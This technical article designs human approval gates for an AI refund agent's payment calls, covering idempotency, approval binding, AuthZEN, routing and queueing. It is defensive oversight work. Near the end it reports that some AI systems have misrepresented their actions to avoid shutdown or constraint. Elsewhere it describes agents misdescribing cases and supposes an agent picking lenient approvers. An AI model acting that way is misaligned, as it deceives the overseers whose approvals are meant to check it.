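Approvals can arrive twice. A manager double-clicks, two managers open the same request, or a messaging service delivers a notification again because it missed the first acknowledgement. The database can settle this with a conditional write like the one for refunds:

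```sql
UPDATE holds
SET    status = 'approved'
WHERE  id = 'H-88'
  AND  status = 'pending'
  AND  expires > now();
```

The first approval changes one row, and the program continues. The second changes none, so the program only tells the second manager that a decision already exists. This also works when two managers disagree, as long as rejections use the same condition. Whoever answers first decides, which may not be the policy the retailer wants, but the refund can't end up both approved and rejected.

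### How an idempotency key prevents a second payment

The conditional write ensures that only one approval counts, but it can't ensure that the payment provider pays only once. The retailer's program may crash after sending the refund request and before receiving the response, so when it restarts, it has no record of whether the customer was paid. If it does nothing, the customer may never be paid, and if it sends the request again, the customer may be paid twice.

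The idempotency key in the record resolves this. According to *Idempotent requests*, the payment company Stripe saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns it for any later request with that key.

| Step | What happens | Paid to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program marks H-88 "sending" and requests $150 with the key `refund-H-88` | $0 |
| 2 | The provider pays and saves the result under that key | $150 |
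| 3 | The reply gets lost, and the program restarts | $150 |
| 4 | The program finds H-88 still marked "sending" and repeats the request with the same key | $150 |
| 5 | The provider finds the key and returns the saved result without paying | $150 |

If step 4 used a new key, the provider would treat the request as a different refund and pay another $150. Every attempt at the same refund must therefore use the same key. Bhayani (2026), in *Idempotency is a must-have for reliable AI agent operations*, recommends one key for each logical operation. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) warns that a key stored only in the model's context disappears after a crash, so the software must be able to rebuild it from the workflow's saved state. The gate can do this for O-17 because it derives the key from the hold's number. A workflow that generates a random key inside the payment step can't rebuild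 the key if it crashes before saving that step, and it will generate a different one when it reruns the step.

As of March 2026, MCP didn't supply such a key for tool calls. When MarlzRana (2026) drafted code to add one, a reviewer replied that the specification had no such field. A tool's author can label its calls as safe to repeat, but Munjal notes that the protocol doesn't check the label. The retailer's refund server therefore has to manage the keys.

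Stripe also saves errors under the key, so if the first request ended in a server error, repeating it returns the same error for as long as Stripe keeps the key. The program should then check whether a refund exists before it tries a new key. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* adds that Stripe does not save errors that occur before execution begins, such as an invalid argument or too many requests, so the program can resend those requests with the same key once the cause is gone.

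Providers eventually discard keys, some after 24 hours. A manager can still take three days to decide, because the provider first receives the key when the refund is sent. But if a program loses the provider's reply on Friday and repeats the request on Monday, the key may be gone and the customer could be refunded twice. The retailer should search the provider's list of refunds before repeating the request. A key covers only repeats of one refund, so it doesn't protect against five holds with five keys, or against store credit that the agent gave out while the refund was on hold.

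### The rest of the agent's plan

The refund is often one step in a longer plan. Say the retailer had promised the customer a replacement for a damaged item, but the customer would now rather have money. The agent's plan has four steps:

| Step | When the hold starts | While the manager decides | If the manager refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the replacement parcel | Done | No change | Reinstate the parcel |
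| Refund $150 on O-17 | Held | Wait | Drop |
| Email the customer that the refund is coming | Not started | Wait | Send an explanation instead |
| Correct the address on another order | Not started | Run | No change |

While the refund is held, steps that depend on it wait and unrelated steps go ahead, as in Errico's AARM specification. The software has to know which steps depend on the refund, and the model's account of its plan may be incomplete. A cautious default is to pause every step that changes data on the same order or sends a message about it. MCP partly supports this separation, since a client may use `requestState` only to retry the call that produced it, not for other calls it is making at the same time.

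The completed step is harder to handle. If the manager refuses the refund, the customer has neither the refund nor the replacement, so the retailer has to undo the cancellation. The hold's record should therefore list the steps already taken and the call that reverses each one, because the agent that took them may no longer be running. The reversing calls also need to pass the gate, and they can fail, for instance if another customer has bought the last replacement in stock.

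A different order of steps avoids some of this. If the agent asks for the refund before it cancels the parcel, a refusal leaves nothing to undo. But then the parcel might leave the warehouse while the manager is in meetings, and if the manager later approves the refund, the customer would get both the money and the parcel. The best choice is probably a step that is easy to reverse, such as asking the warehouse to keep the parcel back until the hold ends. An email can't be reversed, so the agent should always send it after the decision.

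The customer may also change the plan during the wait, perhaps by accepting $120 after all. The agent then has to withdraw the $150 request before it proposes the smaller refund. Under MCP's Tasks extension, a server can acknowledge a cancellation without stopping the work, and the manager may approve the $150 just as the agent cancels it. The agent should read the task's final status before it proposes the $120, because if the $150 has already gone out, nothing is left to refund.

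## What an approval covers, and the second check before execution

A customer asks for a refund on order O-31, a $90 lamp. It is her fourth refund this month, so the gate holds the agent's refund call, and a manager approves a refund of $90 to the card she paid with. Before the refund goes out, she writes that she has lost the card and gives a bank account number instead. The agent calls the refund tool again with the new destination. The gate finds an approved refund of $90 on O-31 and lets the call run.

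The manager never agreed to a payment to a new bank account. A refund to the original card is fairly safe to approve because it goes back to whoever paid, but a new bank account may belong to someone who has broken into the customer's account. The gate should have required an approval of this exact call, but it accepted an approval of a similar one.

### What has to match

An approval should count only if five things still hold when the call runs:

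| What the approval is tied to | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Requester | An approval from one customer's chat counts in another |
| Tool | An approval for a refund counts for store credit |
| Exact arguments | The $90 goes to a different account |
| Relevant state | The refund goes out although the bank has since returned the customer's money |
| Expiry | A refund approved in December runs in March |

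The refund agent serves every customer under one account, so the account name alone doesn't show which chat a request came from. The retailer should identify the requester by both the account name and the conversation number, which is already in the record of the hold.

### Comparing two calls by their digests

If the retailer's program runs the stored call after approval, the agent cannot change the destination. But other software may handle the call before it reaches the payment system, and with some gateways the agent has to make the call again. The gate then needs a reliable way to compare the call about to run with the one the manager approved.

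A common method is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a text of any length into a short value called a digest. Changing a single character gives a different digest, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. For a tool call, the function could be:

```python
def digest(requester, tool, arguments):
    call = {
        "requester": requester,
        "tool": tool,
        "arguments": normalise(arguments),
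    }
    return sha256(canonical_json(call))
```

Harmless formatting differences would change the digest if they were not removed first. The same account number can appear with or without spaces, so `normalise` puts such values into one form. JSON allows fields in any order and both `90` and `90.0` for the same number, so `canonical_json` sorts the fields and writes each number in one way. The gate computes the digest when it holds the call, stores it with the approval, and computes it again just before execution. The tool must then receive the normalised arguments.

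In the lamp example, the second call has a different destination, so its digest is different. The gate treats it as a new call and sends it to the manager for a decision.

A badly written `normalise` can undo this protection. If it keeps only the fields its author knew about, and a developer later adds a `destination` argument to the refund tool, the function drops the new field. Otherwise identical refunds to two different accounts then get the same digest. Including every argument is safer, even the free-text reason. The test for duplicate requests could ignore that text, but the manager may have relied on it when approving the refund.

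A digest also can't detect a change in what an argument refers to. If the argument is `"destination": "saved_card"` and the customer replaces the saved card after the approval, the call is identical but the money goes to the new card. The gate should look up which card is saved before it asks the manager, and include that card's identifier in the digest.

### One use, and edits by the manager

The gate has to mark an approval as used, because a second identical call would match the digest even if the refund had already run. It does this with the same kind of conditional write that stops two managers from deciding one hold. Each approval allows one refund, and retries of that refund with the same idempotency key don't count as further uses.

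Many approval screens let the reviewer change the call. The manager might cut the $150 refund on O-17 to $120. This produces a new call with a new digest, and all the rules have to run on it. A $120 refund fits the remaining balance, so it may not need approval at all. But if the manager types 1200 instead of 120, only a fresh run of the rules will catch the mistake, and software that treats the edit as part of the approval would skip that run.

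Editing the call also makes the manager its author, so someone else has to approve it if the amount is above the retailer's threshold for requiring two people. The simplest way to handle an edit is to cancel hold H-88 and open a new one for the edited call.

### The AuthZEN approval profile

These checks are easy enough to build within one company's software. They are harder when the gate, the policy engine and the approval system come from different vendors. McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, proposes a standard set of messages for that case. It is the working draft that the OpenID Foundation approved, and it keeps AuthZEN's true-or-false answer. A refund that needs approval goes through six steps:

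1. The enforcement point asks the decision point about the refund.
2. The decision point answers "false" and adds an object that marks the denial as requestable. The refund must not run. If the object is missing, nobody can request an approval under the profile.
3. The enforcement point submits an access request to an approval service, which may be part of the decision point or a separate product such as a ticketing system.
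4. The service returns a task with an identifier and a status.
5. The enforcement point checks the status at intervals or waits for a notification.
6. After an approval, the enforcement point asks the decision point again, with the approval attached.

For the $150 refund on O-17, the answer in step 2 could be:

```json
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval-701",
    "reason": "approval_required",
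    "access_request": {
      "endpoint": "https://pdp.retailer.example/access/v1/requests",
      "template": "refund_above_balance",
      "expires_at": "2026-12-05T09:10:00Z",
      "binding_token": "eyJhbGciOi..."
    }
  }
}
```

The expiry time here is the deadline for submitting the request. The manager can take longer to decide.

The binding token ties the approval request to this denial. Without that link, a faulty or compromised enforcement point could request approval for a refund that the decision point never considered. The decision point normally signs the token, and the enforcement point must return it unchanged. The approval service checks the signature, confirms that the token is meant for this service and is still fresh, and compares its contents with the request. The token can contain the original subject, resource, action and relevant context, or a SHA-256 digest of them.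 McGuinness recommends including the values themselves because two vendors can then compare them field by field without having to produce identical text. If the service can look up the denial by its `evaluation_id`, it doesn't need a token.

The comparison always includes the subject, resource and action, but it includes only the context fields that the decision point has listed. In the AuthZEN request shown early on, the amount and currency are in the context, so if the list leaves out `amount`, an approval for a $150 refund also covers a $300 refund. If the tool has a destination and the list omits it, the mistake with the lamp can happen under the standard too. Fields that always change, such as the time of the request, have to stay off the list, or no later request would match.

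### Task states and the approval object

A task starts as `pending` and moves once to a final state: `approved`, `denied`, `expired`, `cancelled` or `failed`. A request can bundle several items, and its state is `partial` if they end in different states. The enforcement point then has to check each item and run a separate evaluation for each approved one. It must treat any state it doesn't recognise as not approved.

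The task can outlast the program that created it. Another copy of the program can take over the identifier, provided it can show that it is authorized to act on that task. A notification that the task is approved isn't enough to proceed unless it includes the result, so the program normally fetches the result from the service. For O-17, the result could contain this approval:

```json
{
  "id": "apr-31",
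  "approved_at": "2026-12-05T10:00:00Z",
  "approved_until": "2026-12-05T14:00:00Z",
  "state": "eyJhbGciOi..."
}
```

The enforcement point copies the whole object into the context of its new request. If the decision point shares a database with the approval service, it can look up `apr-31`. Otherwise it relies on `state`, which the approval service can sign. The signed value names the intended decision point, so other decision points can't accept it, and any identifier inside it must match `apr-31`. The decision point must also confirm that the approval applies to this requester, order, action and context, so copying `apr-31` into a request about a different order, such as O-22, doesn't authorize that request.

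The approval scope is the set of calls that one approval can count towards. By default, it is the request that the decision point denied. But the profile doesn't limit the approval to a single use, so an identical $150 refund on O-17 at one o'clock would still be in scope. The retailer itself has to mark the approval as used.

### An approval as one input

In an article on the profile, McGuinness describes how companies often handle approvals now. An agent gets stuck, somebody receives a message on Slack and clicks "approve", and a colleague changes a setting to let the agent through. Nobody connects the approval with the original denial or changes the setting back, so a decision about one task becomes a permanent exception.

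Under the profile, the approval changes no setting. The decision point reads it as one more fact, as it would read a person's role, and then applies the current rules. For refunds, these could be:

```python
def decide(call, order, approval):
    if order.charged_back:
        return "deny"
    left = order.paid - order.refunded
    if call.amount <= left:
        return "allow"
    if approval and approval.covers(call):
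        return "allow"
    return "hold"
```

The chargeback rule comes first, so no approval can override it. An approval affects the decision only where the rules allow it to, which here means refunds above the balance. In AuthZEN's terms, the last line returns "false" with the object that marks the denial as requestable.

The profile defines reasons that a decision point can give when it refuses a call despite an approval, along with a suggested next step:

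| Reason | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| `approval_expired` | It is after 14:00, or the manager has withdrawn the approval | Request a new approval |
| `out_of_scope` | The new call is for $160 | Request a new approval |
| `grant_pending` | Another system hasn't yet recorded a permission that the approval created | Try again later |
| `policy_denied` | The bank has reversed the customer's payment | Stop |
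| `approval_unverifiable` | The signature on the approval is invalid | Stop |

These reasons keep the agent from repeating a call that can't succeed, or from sending the manager a second request when approval wouldn't help.

Evaluating every held call twice adds work, but McGuinness points out that the second evaluation runs once per approval, on a decision point that the call already depends on. An evaluation usually takes milliseconds and the manager may take hours, so the added delay is hardly a reason to skip it.

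### Approved at ten, charged back at eleven

The reason for a second evaluation is that circumstances can change during those hours. At 10:00, the manager approves the $150 refund on O-17. The customer has already complained to her bank, and at 11:00 the bank reverses her original $300 payment (a chargeback). At noon, the retailer's program resumes the refund.

The approval is genuine, unexpired and for exactly this call, so a program that checks only for an approval pays the refund. The customer has then received $180 + $300 + $150 = $630 on a $300 order. With a second evaluation, the decision point reads the order's current status, and the first rule stops the refund.

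This works only if somebody has written that rule, because a re-evaluation only detects changes that the rules check for. Suppose there is no chargeback, but at 11:00 a shop gives the customer $50 back at the counter. The refunded total is now $230, which leaves a balance of $70. The manager approved a refund that exceeded the balance by $30, and it would now exceed it by $80. The function above still allows the refund, because the order hasn't been charged back and the approval covers $150.

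So the approval should include the facts the manager relied on. The retailer could put `refunded: 180` in the request's context and list it among the fields that must match. At noon the figure is 230, so the approval no longer applies and the manager gets a new request. A limit works better than an exact figure because the refund can still go ahead if the total has fallen after an earlier payment bounced. If the approval requires total refunds to stay within $330, a $150 refund on top of $230 is too much because it brings the total to $380. AuthZEN compares context fields for equality, so the retailer would have to check such a limit in its own rules.

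Tying the approval to the whole order record would be too strict, as tying it to a version number was, because correcting the delivery address would cancel the approval.

A short gap remains between the second evaluation and the payment. The conditional write or reservation described earlier protects against other refunds in that gap, but there is no protection against a chargeback that arrives after the payment.

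### CIBA and approvals that end in a token

An older standard, *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (CIBA) (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), also lets software ask a person for consent on another device. For example, a bank clerk's computer sends a customer's phone number to an identity provider. The provider contacts the customer's phone, where the customer logs in and consents. The clerk's software then receives an access token, either by requesting it at intervals or through a message from the provider.

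The OpenID Foundation compares the approval profile to CIBA. In both, software sends a request, a person answers somewhere else, and the software collects the result later. CIBA ends by issuing a token, which the agent could use for whatever its scopes permit until it expires. If the refund agent obtained a `refunds:write` token this way at 10:00, the chargeback at 11:00 wouldn't affect the token. Under the approval profile, the software instead queries the decision point again. McGuinness adds that the refund agent already has a valid token, so its problem is the lack of a decision about this refund, not a missing login.

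CIBA's request can include a short message, such as a code, that appears on both devices so the customer can see that the two screens belong together. Fernandez and colleagues recommend keeping the message short, and it doesn't restrict what the token can do. CIBA could still help with one part of the retailer's process, confirming that the person who answers on the manager's phone is the manager.

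A token can also be limited to a single operation. Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, including McGuinness, propose a way to do this in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (2026). When an agent tries to make a sensitive payment, the payment server returns a signed description of it, for example £5,000 to Example Ltd. An authorization server obtains the approval and issues a token for that payment, on the same terms or narrower ones. The agent passes the description along but can't alter it. The approval must not be based on the agent's own summary, because an agent that has misread a request will probably misdescribe it too.

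In Rosomakho and colleagues' example, the token lasts 120 seconds, and they recommend that the payment server accept it only once if the operation is high impact. But the two minutes start when the token is issued, which may be long after the manager's decision. If the agent doesn't collect the result until noon, it could receive a fresh token based on a two-hour-old approval, so the payment server should check the order before it pays. With that check, the two drafts offer similar protection, and the choice depends mostly on whether a company's systems already use a decision point or tokens.

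### One refund, or an hour of refunds

Engineers disagree about how much a single approval should cover. TrueFoundry's gateway lets a manager approve only the pending call (one-execution approval) or every call by the same requester to the same tool on the same server until the approval expires (a time-based grant). Wang, writing for the company, acknowledges that later calls under a time-based grant may run with arguments nobody has reviewed.

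The argument for grants is that repeated questions are often pointless, since a manager who has let an agent search customer records once will give the same answer the next forty times. McGuinness makes a similar case for agents that discover that they need many small permissions as they work, and expects broad approvals to reduce the number of requests by orders of magnitude. In the profile's example, an agent needs a search tool in a sales system, and its owner approves the whole group of sales tools for seven days.

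That reasoning fails for refunds because whether to approve one depends on its arguments. Suppose the manager approves the $90 refund on the lamp with a one-hour grant. The refund agent handles every customer under one account, so the grant covers them all. If other rules allow up to $500 per refund and the agent makes 40 refunds in that hour, it could pay out as much as $20,000 under that one approval. Wang recommends approving a single execution, or adding a separate rule on the arguments, for actions that are irreversible or depend heavily on their arguments. Restricting a grant to one requester prevents other agents from using it, but only if each agent has its own identity.

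Even the seven-day grant is riskier than it looks, because it covers a group of tools. The example starts with a search, but a sales system may also have tools that change or export records. A person who approves a group should at least see which tools are in it and whether the approval would also cover tools added during the seven days.

A limited grant avoids much of the problem. Reply's *Agentic checkout beyond the hype* describes a payment arrangement where a customer authenticates once to set a maximum amount, a frequency and a recipient. Later payments within those limits need no new authentication. After a faulty batch of lamps, the retailer's manager could similarly approve refunds of up to $30 above the balance on orders for that lamp, to the original card only, with a total limit of $600 until Friday.

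At the earlier figures of $5 for a review and $2 for the delay, reviewing 20 such refunds individually would cost $140, while the grant costs about $7. The retailer can lose at most $600 above the customers' balances. For this to work, the gate must keep a running total for the grant and check every refund against all the grant's limits. The grant is in effect a temporary rule written by a manager, so the retailer should test it as carefully as any other rule.

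### Amount and payee in European payment law

European law already requires consent to be tied to the details of a payment, which it calls dynamic linking. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, part of an EU regulation that also applies in retained form in the UK, requires that the payer see the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates it. The payment provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering.

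This would have prevented the account switch in the lamp case. The rules govern payers and their payment providers, so they don't apply to a manager's approval inside a company, but they are a sensible minimum for one. A refund approval also needs to cover the reason for the payment and the state of the order, which the rules don't.

The rule for batches is looser. When a payer approves several payments at once, the code has to match the total and the list of payees. If the total is $300 for two customers, that rule alone doesn't determine how much each one gets. A retailer that lets a manager approve 20 refunds with one click should therefore compute a digest over every line.

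The EU has no separate rules for payments by AI agents. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects the outcome of disputes to depend on whether the user authorized the payee, the amount and the timing, and whether anybody can prove it. Ashurst, another law firm, advises that the payer must authenticate both when an agent initiates a payment and when it sets up a mandate for later ones. The European Parliament is due to vote on replacement payment rules on 14 December 2026. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, most of them wouldn't apply until late 2028 or 2029.

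### Approvals signed with a passkey

A database entry that reads "approved by manager" is only as trustworthy as the software that wrote it. A cryptographic signature from the manager's own device is harder to fake. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes two products that use this idea. HYPR's AgentPass sends sensitive actions to an employee, who authorizes them with a passkey. With Proof's x401, the user approves an action with a biometric check, and a key in protected hardware then signs evidence linking the person's verified identity to the approved terms. The business that receives the agent's request can check the evidence itself.

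A passkey is a private key that stays under the user's control, typically on a phone or laptop that unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN. To log the user in, a server sends a random number and the device signs it. If an approval works the same way, the signature shows that the manager was present at 10:00 but not which refund she approved. To tie the signature to the refund, the server has to derive the number from the digest of the call and a fresh random value. The signature is then valid only for that refund, and an auditor can check it years later if the retailer keeps the call, the random value and the manager's public key.

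The manager still can't read a digest, so a tampered approval page can show her $90 while her device signs a refund of $900. The European requirement to protect the payer's screen addresses this weakness. The signature on the 10:00 approval also remains valid at noon even if the order has changed, so the program still needs the second evaluation.

### What the audit record must link

Suppose an accountant finds a $150 payment on the bank statement and wants to know why it went out. She should be able to trace it back, one identifier at a time, to the agent's original proposal. For O-17, assuming no chargeback, the records would be:

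| Event | Identifier | What to keep | Points back to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluation | `eval-701` | The call, its digest, the rule's version, the figures used | Conversation C-5521 |
| Hold | `H-88` | The stored call and the request shown to the manager | `eval-701` |
| Approval | `apr-31` | Who approved, when, the scope, the expiry and any signature | `H-88` |
| Second evaluation | `eval-702` | The figures at noon, the rules in force, the decision | `apr-31` |
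| Payment | The provider's refund number | The amount, the destination, the idempotency key | `eval-702` |

McGuinness recommends keeping the first evaluation's identifier in the approval record. The second evaluation needs its own entry because its figures may differ from the ones the manager saw. Without that entry, nobody can tell whether the program checked for a chargeback at noon or relied on the approval.

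The last link is the easiest to lose, because the payment provider's records are outside the retailer's systems. Wang cautions that the request number in TrueFoundry's result lets an auditor match a call with its approval, but the result doesn't necessarily include the approver's name, the time or the reason. The approval and payment records also need to agree. In the lamp case, even if a log correctly connected the manager's approval with the payment, the accountant would have to compare the destinations to discover that the $90 went to the wrong account. The retailer can automate this comparison by checking the digest in each approval against the details of the payment that followed.

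The record should also include refused calls. If the bank had reversed the customer's payment at 11:00, the chain would end at `eval-702` with the reason `policy_denied`. The manager who approved the refund and the customer who heard about it will both want to know why no money arrived. Because these records contain names, complaints and sometimes bank details, the retailer also needs to set a date for deleting them, which should be later than the last day a customer can dispute the payment.

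## Finding the right person and giving them what they need to decide

An audit trail can show that a manager approved the $150 refund on O-17, but not whether she was the right person to ask. Most companies have at least four candidates: the person who asked the agent to act, the owner of the record it would change, the holder of the budget, and the security team.

### Four candidates for one refund

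On O-17 the customer asked for the refund, so her approval would add nothing. An employee who gives the agent a task can at least confirm that the agent understood it. PromptQL's *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026) describes the vendor's own workplace assistant, where an action waits for approval from whoever requested it and runs with that person's permissions. This is reasonable for filing a bug report. But a support clerk who tells the refund agent to pay her cousin will also confirm the payment, so separation of duties requires someone else to approve it.

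The orders team maintains the record of O-17 and knows better than anyone whether its figures are right, but it has no authority to give a customer $30 more than she paid.

The support manager does have that authority, because she has a budget for goodwill. The $90 refund on the lamp, order O-31, is also small enough for her to approve, but the customer gave a new bank account, and she can't tell whose it is.

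The security team can check the account's recent logins and changes to the customer's details, but it would be a poor choice to decide O-17. Its staff get blamed for fraud and rarely for a lost customer, so they would probably refuse too many goodwill refunds.

The right approver therefore depends on why the gate held the call:

| Reason for the hold | What someone has to decide | Approver |
|---|---|---|
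| Refunds on O-17 would exceed the price by $30 | Is keeping this customer worth $30? | Support manager |
| The $90 for O-31 would go to a new bank account | Does the account belong to the customer? | Security team |
| A sofa came back with a torn seat | Did the customer tear it? | Returns desk, which owns the return record |
| A clerk asked for a refund on "the lamp", but the order has two | Which lamp did she mean? | The clerk |

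The clerk's answer settles only which lamp she meant. If another rule also holds the refund, someone else still has to approve it.

### Routing a hold

The retailer can write these choices down as a function that takes the rules that fired, the amount and the order:

```python
def approvers_for(hold, order):
    needed = set()
    if "refund-above-balance" in hold.rules:
        excess = order.refunded + hold.amount - order.paid
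        needed.add("support manager" if excess <= 100
                   else "finance director")
    if "new-bank-account" in hold.rules:
        needed.add("security team")
    if "damage-disputed" in hold.rules:
        needed.add(order.returns_desk)
    return needed or {"duty manager"}
```

For O-17 the excess is $30, so the request goes to the support manager. The function uses the excess rather than the full $150 because $30 is what she would be giving away. It gets the returns desk from the order record, since each warehouse has its own. If a refund exceeds the balance and also goes to a new bank account, both the support manager and the security team have to approve it.

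The default in the last line is easy to forget. Without it, if somebody adds a hold rule for gift cards but no route for it, the function returns an empty set. A program that waits until everyone in the set has approved would then release the call at once, because there is nobody to wait for.

The agent should have no say in when a call goes to a human or who reviews it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when a call needs human approval. The same reasoning applies to choosing the approver, because an agent that could pick its own might learn to pick whoever says yes most often.

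The function returns roles, and a staff rota gives the name of the person on duty for each one. PromptQL advises against sending requests to a generic admin alias. Everyone who reads a shared mailbox can assume that a colleague will answer. Shared names also prevent the log from showing who made each decision. In Cloudflare's sample approval screen, the "Approve" button sends the fixed name "admin", so a company that copied it would record every decision under that name. The retailer should take the name from the approver's login.

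### Substitutes and second approvers

If the software has no way to name a substitute when an approver goes on holiday, people share passwords, and the log then shows the substitute's decisions under the absent approver's name. A proper delegation specifies the substitute, the kinds of hold it covers, a start and end date, and a limit no higher than the approver's own. The log should record both names, as in "Ana, for Ben". PromptQL also recommends letting a manager reassign a single request, which helps when the approver knows the customer personally.

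Delegation can undo a rule that requires two people. Say a large refund needs Ana from support and Ben from finance, and Ben names Ana as his substitute for the week. Ana now holds both roles. After applying substitutions, the gate has to check that two different people have decided.

Cloudflare's sample code for multiple approvers does part of this. It counts approvals up to a required number and refuses a second one from the same user ID. It doesn't check roles, so two support clerks could satisfy a rule meant to require one person from support and one from finance. Its data format also lists rejections, but the approval function never reads them, so a refund that the finance director has rejected could still run once enough other people approve. For payments, a single rejection should end the request.

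A second approver also makes the wait longer. If each person independently answers within an hour 80% of the time, both do so only 64% of the time. The second person is most useful when she decides without seeing the first person's answer, since otherwise she may simply rely on it.

### When nobody answers

Hold H-88, the $150 refund on O-17, expires at 17:00. If the gate created it at 09:00, the retailer could plan the day like this:

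| Time | What happens if nobody has decided |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The support manager gets the request |
| 10:00 | She gets a reminder |
| 11:00 | Her deputy gets the request too |
| 14:00 | The head of support gets it too |
| 17:00 | The request expires, and the refund doesn't run |

Escalation means passing an unanswered request to someone else. If the manager is in meetings until noon, her deputy can decide at 11. Everyone on the list needs enough authority to approve this refund, so a deputy with a $20 limit doesn't help. Cloudflare's sample for employee expenses sends a reminder after 4 hours and escalates after 24, which is fine for expenses but too slow for a customer waiting in a chat.

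A company needs both escalation and expiry, though they are sometimes presented as alternatives. Escalation gives a request a better chance of an answer, but eventually there is nobody more senior to ask, and expiry determines what happens then. Escalation has to happen while the request is still open. Cloudflare's documentation suggests that a program "escalate or auto-reject" when time runs out, but its sample reports that it is escalating to a manager and then raises an error, which ends the workflow, so no manager receives the request.

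Refusing requests when they expire is simple and keeps the queue short, and PromptQL recommends it for stale requests. But a customer with a good claim can be refused because somebody was ill. This matters most where the law requires the retailer to pay by a certain date. The retailer should keep escalating those refunds until a person decides, and it has to employ enough people to make that possible.

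An expired request also shouldn't count as a refusal. If a retailer stores refusals with the order so that a customer can't keep asking until someone gives in, treating an expiry as a refusal would permanently bar a valid claim because the manager was away. The system needs to record the two outcomes separately and send a different message for each. After an expiry, the customer should be told "We have not been able to decide yet", because "We have refused your refund" would be false.

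The third possibility is to let the call run if nobody objects. Most held calls are fine, but this rule removes the check whenever approvers are busy or asleep, and a fraudster can keep them busy. Two hundred false claims would take one person ten hours to review at three minutes each, and every claim she didn't reach in time would be paid. The log would have no approver's name for those claims, because nobody made a decision.

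Letting the agent act without a reply is sometimes reasonable. A retailer might let it change a product description an hour after telling the shop manager, unless she stops it. This works if staff can change the text back. The retailer should call this a delayed action with an alert and not record the manager's silence as an approval.

### Eighty holds a day

Whether people answer in time depends mostly on how many requests they get. Suppose the retailer's agents make 4,000 calls a day and the gate holds 2% of them:

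4,000 × 0.02 = 80 holds

80 × 3 minutes = 240 minutes, or 4 hours

One person working eight hours would be busy half the time, which looks comfortable. If the holds arrive at random but at a steady rate through those eight hours, it is. For one approver who takes the same time over each request, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts as

*W* = *ρs* / 2(1 − *ρ*)

where *s* is the length of a review and *ρ* is the share of the day spent reviewing. With *s* = 3 minutes and *ρ* = 0.5, the wait is 1.5 minutes. It grows quickly as the approver gets busier. If the gate held 3.6% of calls, she would have 144 reviews and be busy 90% of the time, and the average wait would be 13.5 minutes. The number of holds has not even doubled, but the wait is nine times as long.

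The steady rate is the weak assumption. Customers write during their lunch break, after work, and on the day a faulty product makes the news. Suppose 60 of the 80 holds arrive between noon and one o'clock, exactly one a minute, with nothing waiting beforehand. An approver finishes one every three minutes, so the queue grows by two requests every three minutes:

| Approvers on duty | Average wait | Longest wait |
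|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 minutes | 118 minutes |
| 2 | 14.5 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 3 | None | None |

The day still contains four hours of work, but the retailer needs three people at noon to avoid a queue. Even they would sometimes fall behind, because real requests don't arrive exactly a minute apart. Employing three full-time approvers for four hours of reviews would be wasteful, so it makes more sense to train people who do other work and call on them at lunchtime.

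Holds wait longer at night. Suppose 30 of the holds arrive between 18:00 and 08:00, when no approver is working. A refund held at 22:00 waits ten hours before anyone can look at it. At 08:00 there are 90 minutes of reviews in the queue, so a single approver finishes at about 09:30. If every hold expires after eight hours, as H-88 does, those from before midnight expire before anyone sees them. The retailer can pay someone to work at night, or count only working hours towards the expiry and tell customers to expect an answer in the morning.

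A single average for the whole day would hide all this. If the 50 daytime requests wait two minutes each, the median is two minutes however long the night requests wait. Tracking the share of holds decided within an hour, separately for each hour of arrival, is more useful. PromptQL suggests logging when each notification went out, when the reviewer responded and whether the request escalated, which is enough to calculate that share.

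### What the approver should see

Three minutes is enough for a refund only if the approver doesn't have to search for the facts. For H-88, the retailer could show this:

```
REFUND H-88                                Decide by 17:00

Action     Pay $150 to the original card, order O-17
Now        Paid $300, refunded $180, balance $120
After      Refunded $330, which is $30 above the price
Rule       refund-above-balance, version 12
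Undo       Possible until the provider sends the money.
           After that, the customer has to pay it back.
Evidence   Payment provider: $180 refund completed 27 Nov
           Carrier: parcel delivered 21 Nov
           Conversation C-5521

Agent's note (unverified)
           "First refund failed. Customer is still owed $150."

[ Approve $150 ]   [ Refuse ]   [ Send back with a comment ]
```

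The action shown to the approver has to include every argument, as Cloudflare also recommends. A screen that showed the amount but not the destination would have misled the manager who approved the lamp refund. Cloudflare's own sample fills its list of pending requests with a placeholder amount of 0, so the approver sees a card headed "$0" unless the developer replaces it.

"Now" and "After" show the change. A request that reads only "Refund $150?" looks routine and doesn't show the $30. The manager can see from the rule which decision is hers to make. Without it, she might check whether the parcel arrived and never think about the balance.

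An approver needs to be more careful when staff can't easily undo an action. The six-agency guidance recommends classifying agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, so a company that has followed it already has this information and only needs to show it to the approver.

PromptQL's list of contents is a good start: the target, its current state, the requested change, the reason, and a link to the conversation where the proposal began. It omits the rule that fired and whether anyone can undo the action. For a refund, the linked conversation gives the customer's account, but the manager also needs the payment records.

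PromptQL also lets a reviewer comment on a proposal, and the agent then revises it and puts it back in the queue. This suits a badly worded email. A revised refund is a new call, so the gate has to check it again.

### Why the agent's summary isn't evidence

On the H-88 screen, the agent's note contradicts the provider's record. The customer said her first refund had never arrived, and the agent believed her. Someone who read only the note would think the retailer owed her $150 and would approve it out of fairness.

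Rosomakho and colleagues warned that an agent will probably misdescribe a case it has misread, so its note is least reliable when the tool call is wrong. If a customer has deliberately misled the agent, the note presents her story in the company's calm language, which makes it more convincing. The six agencies add that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions to avoid being shut down or constrained.

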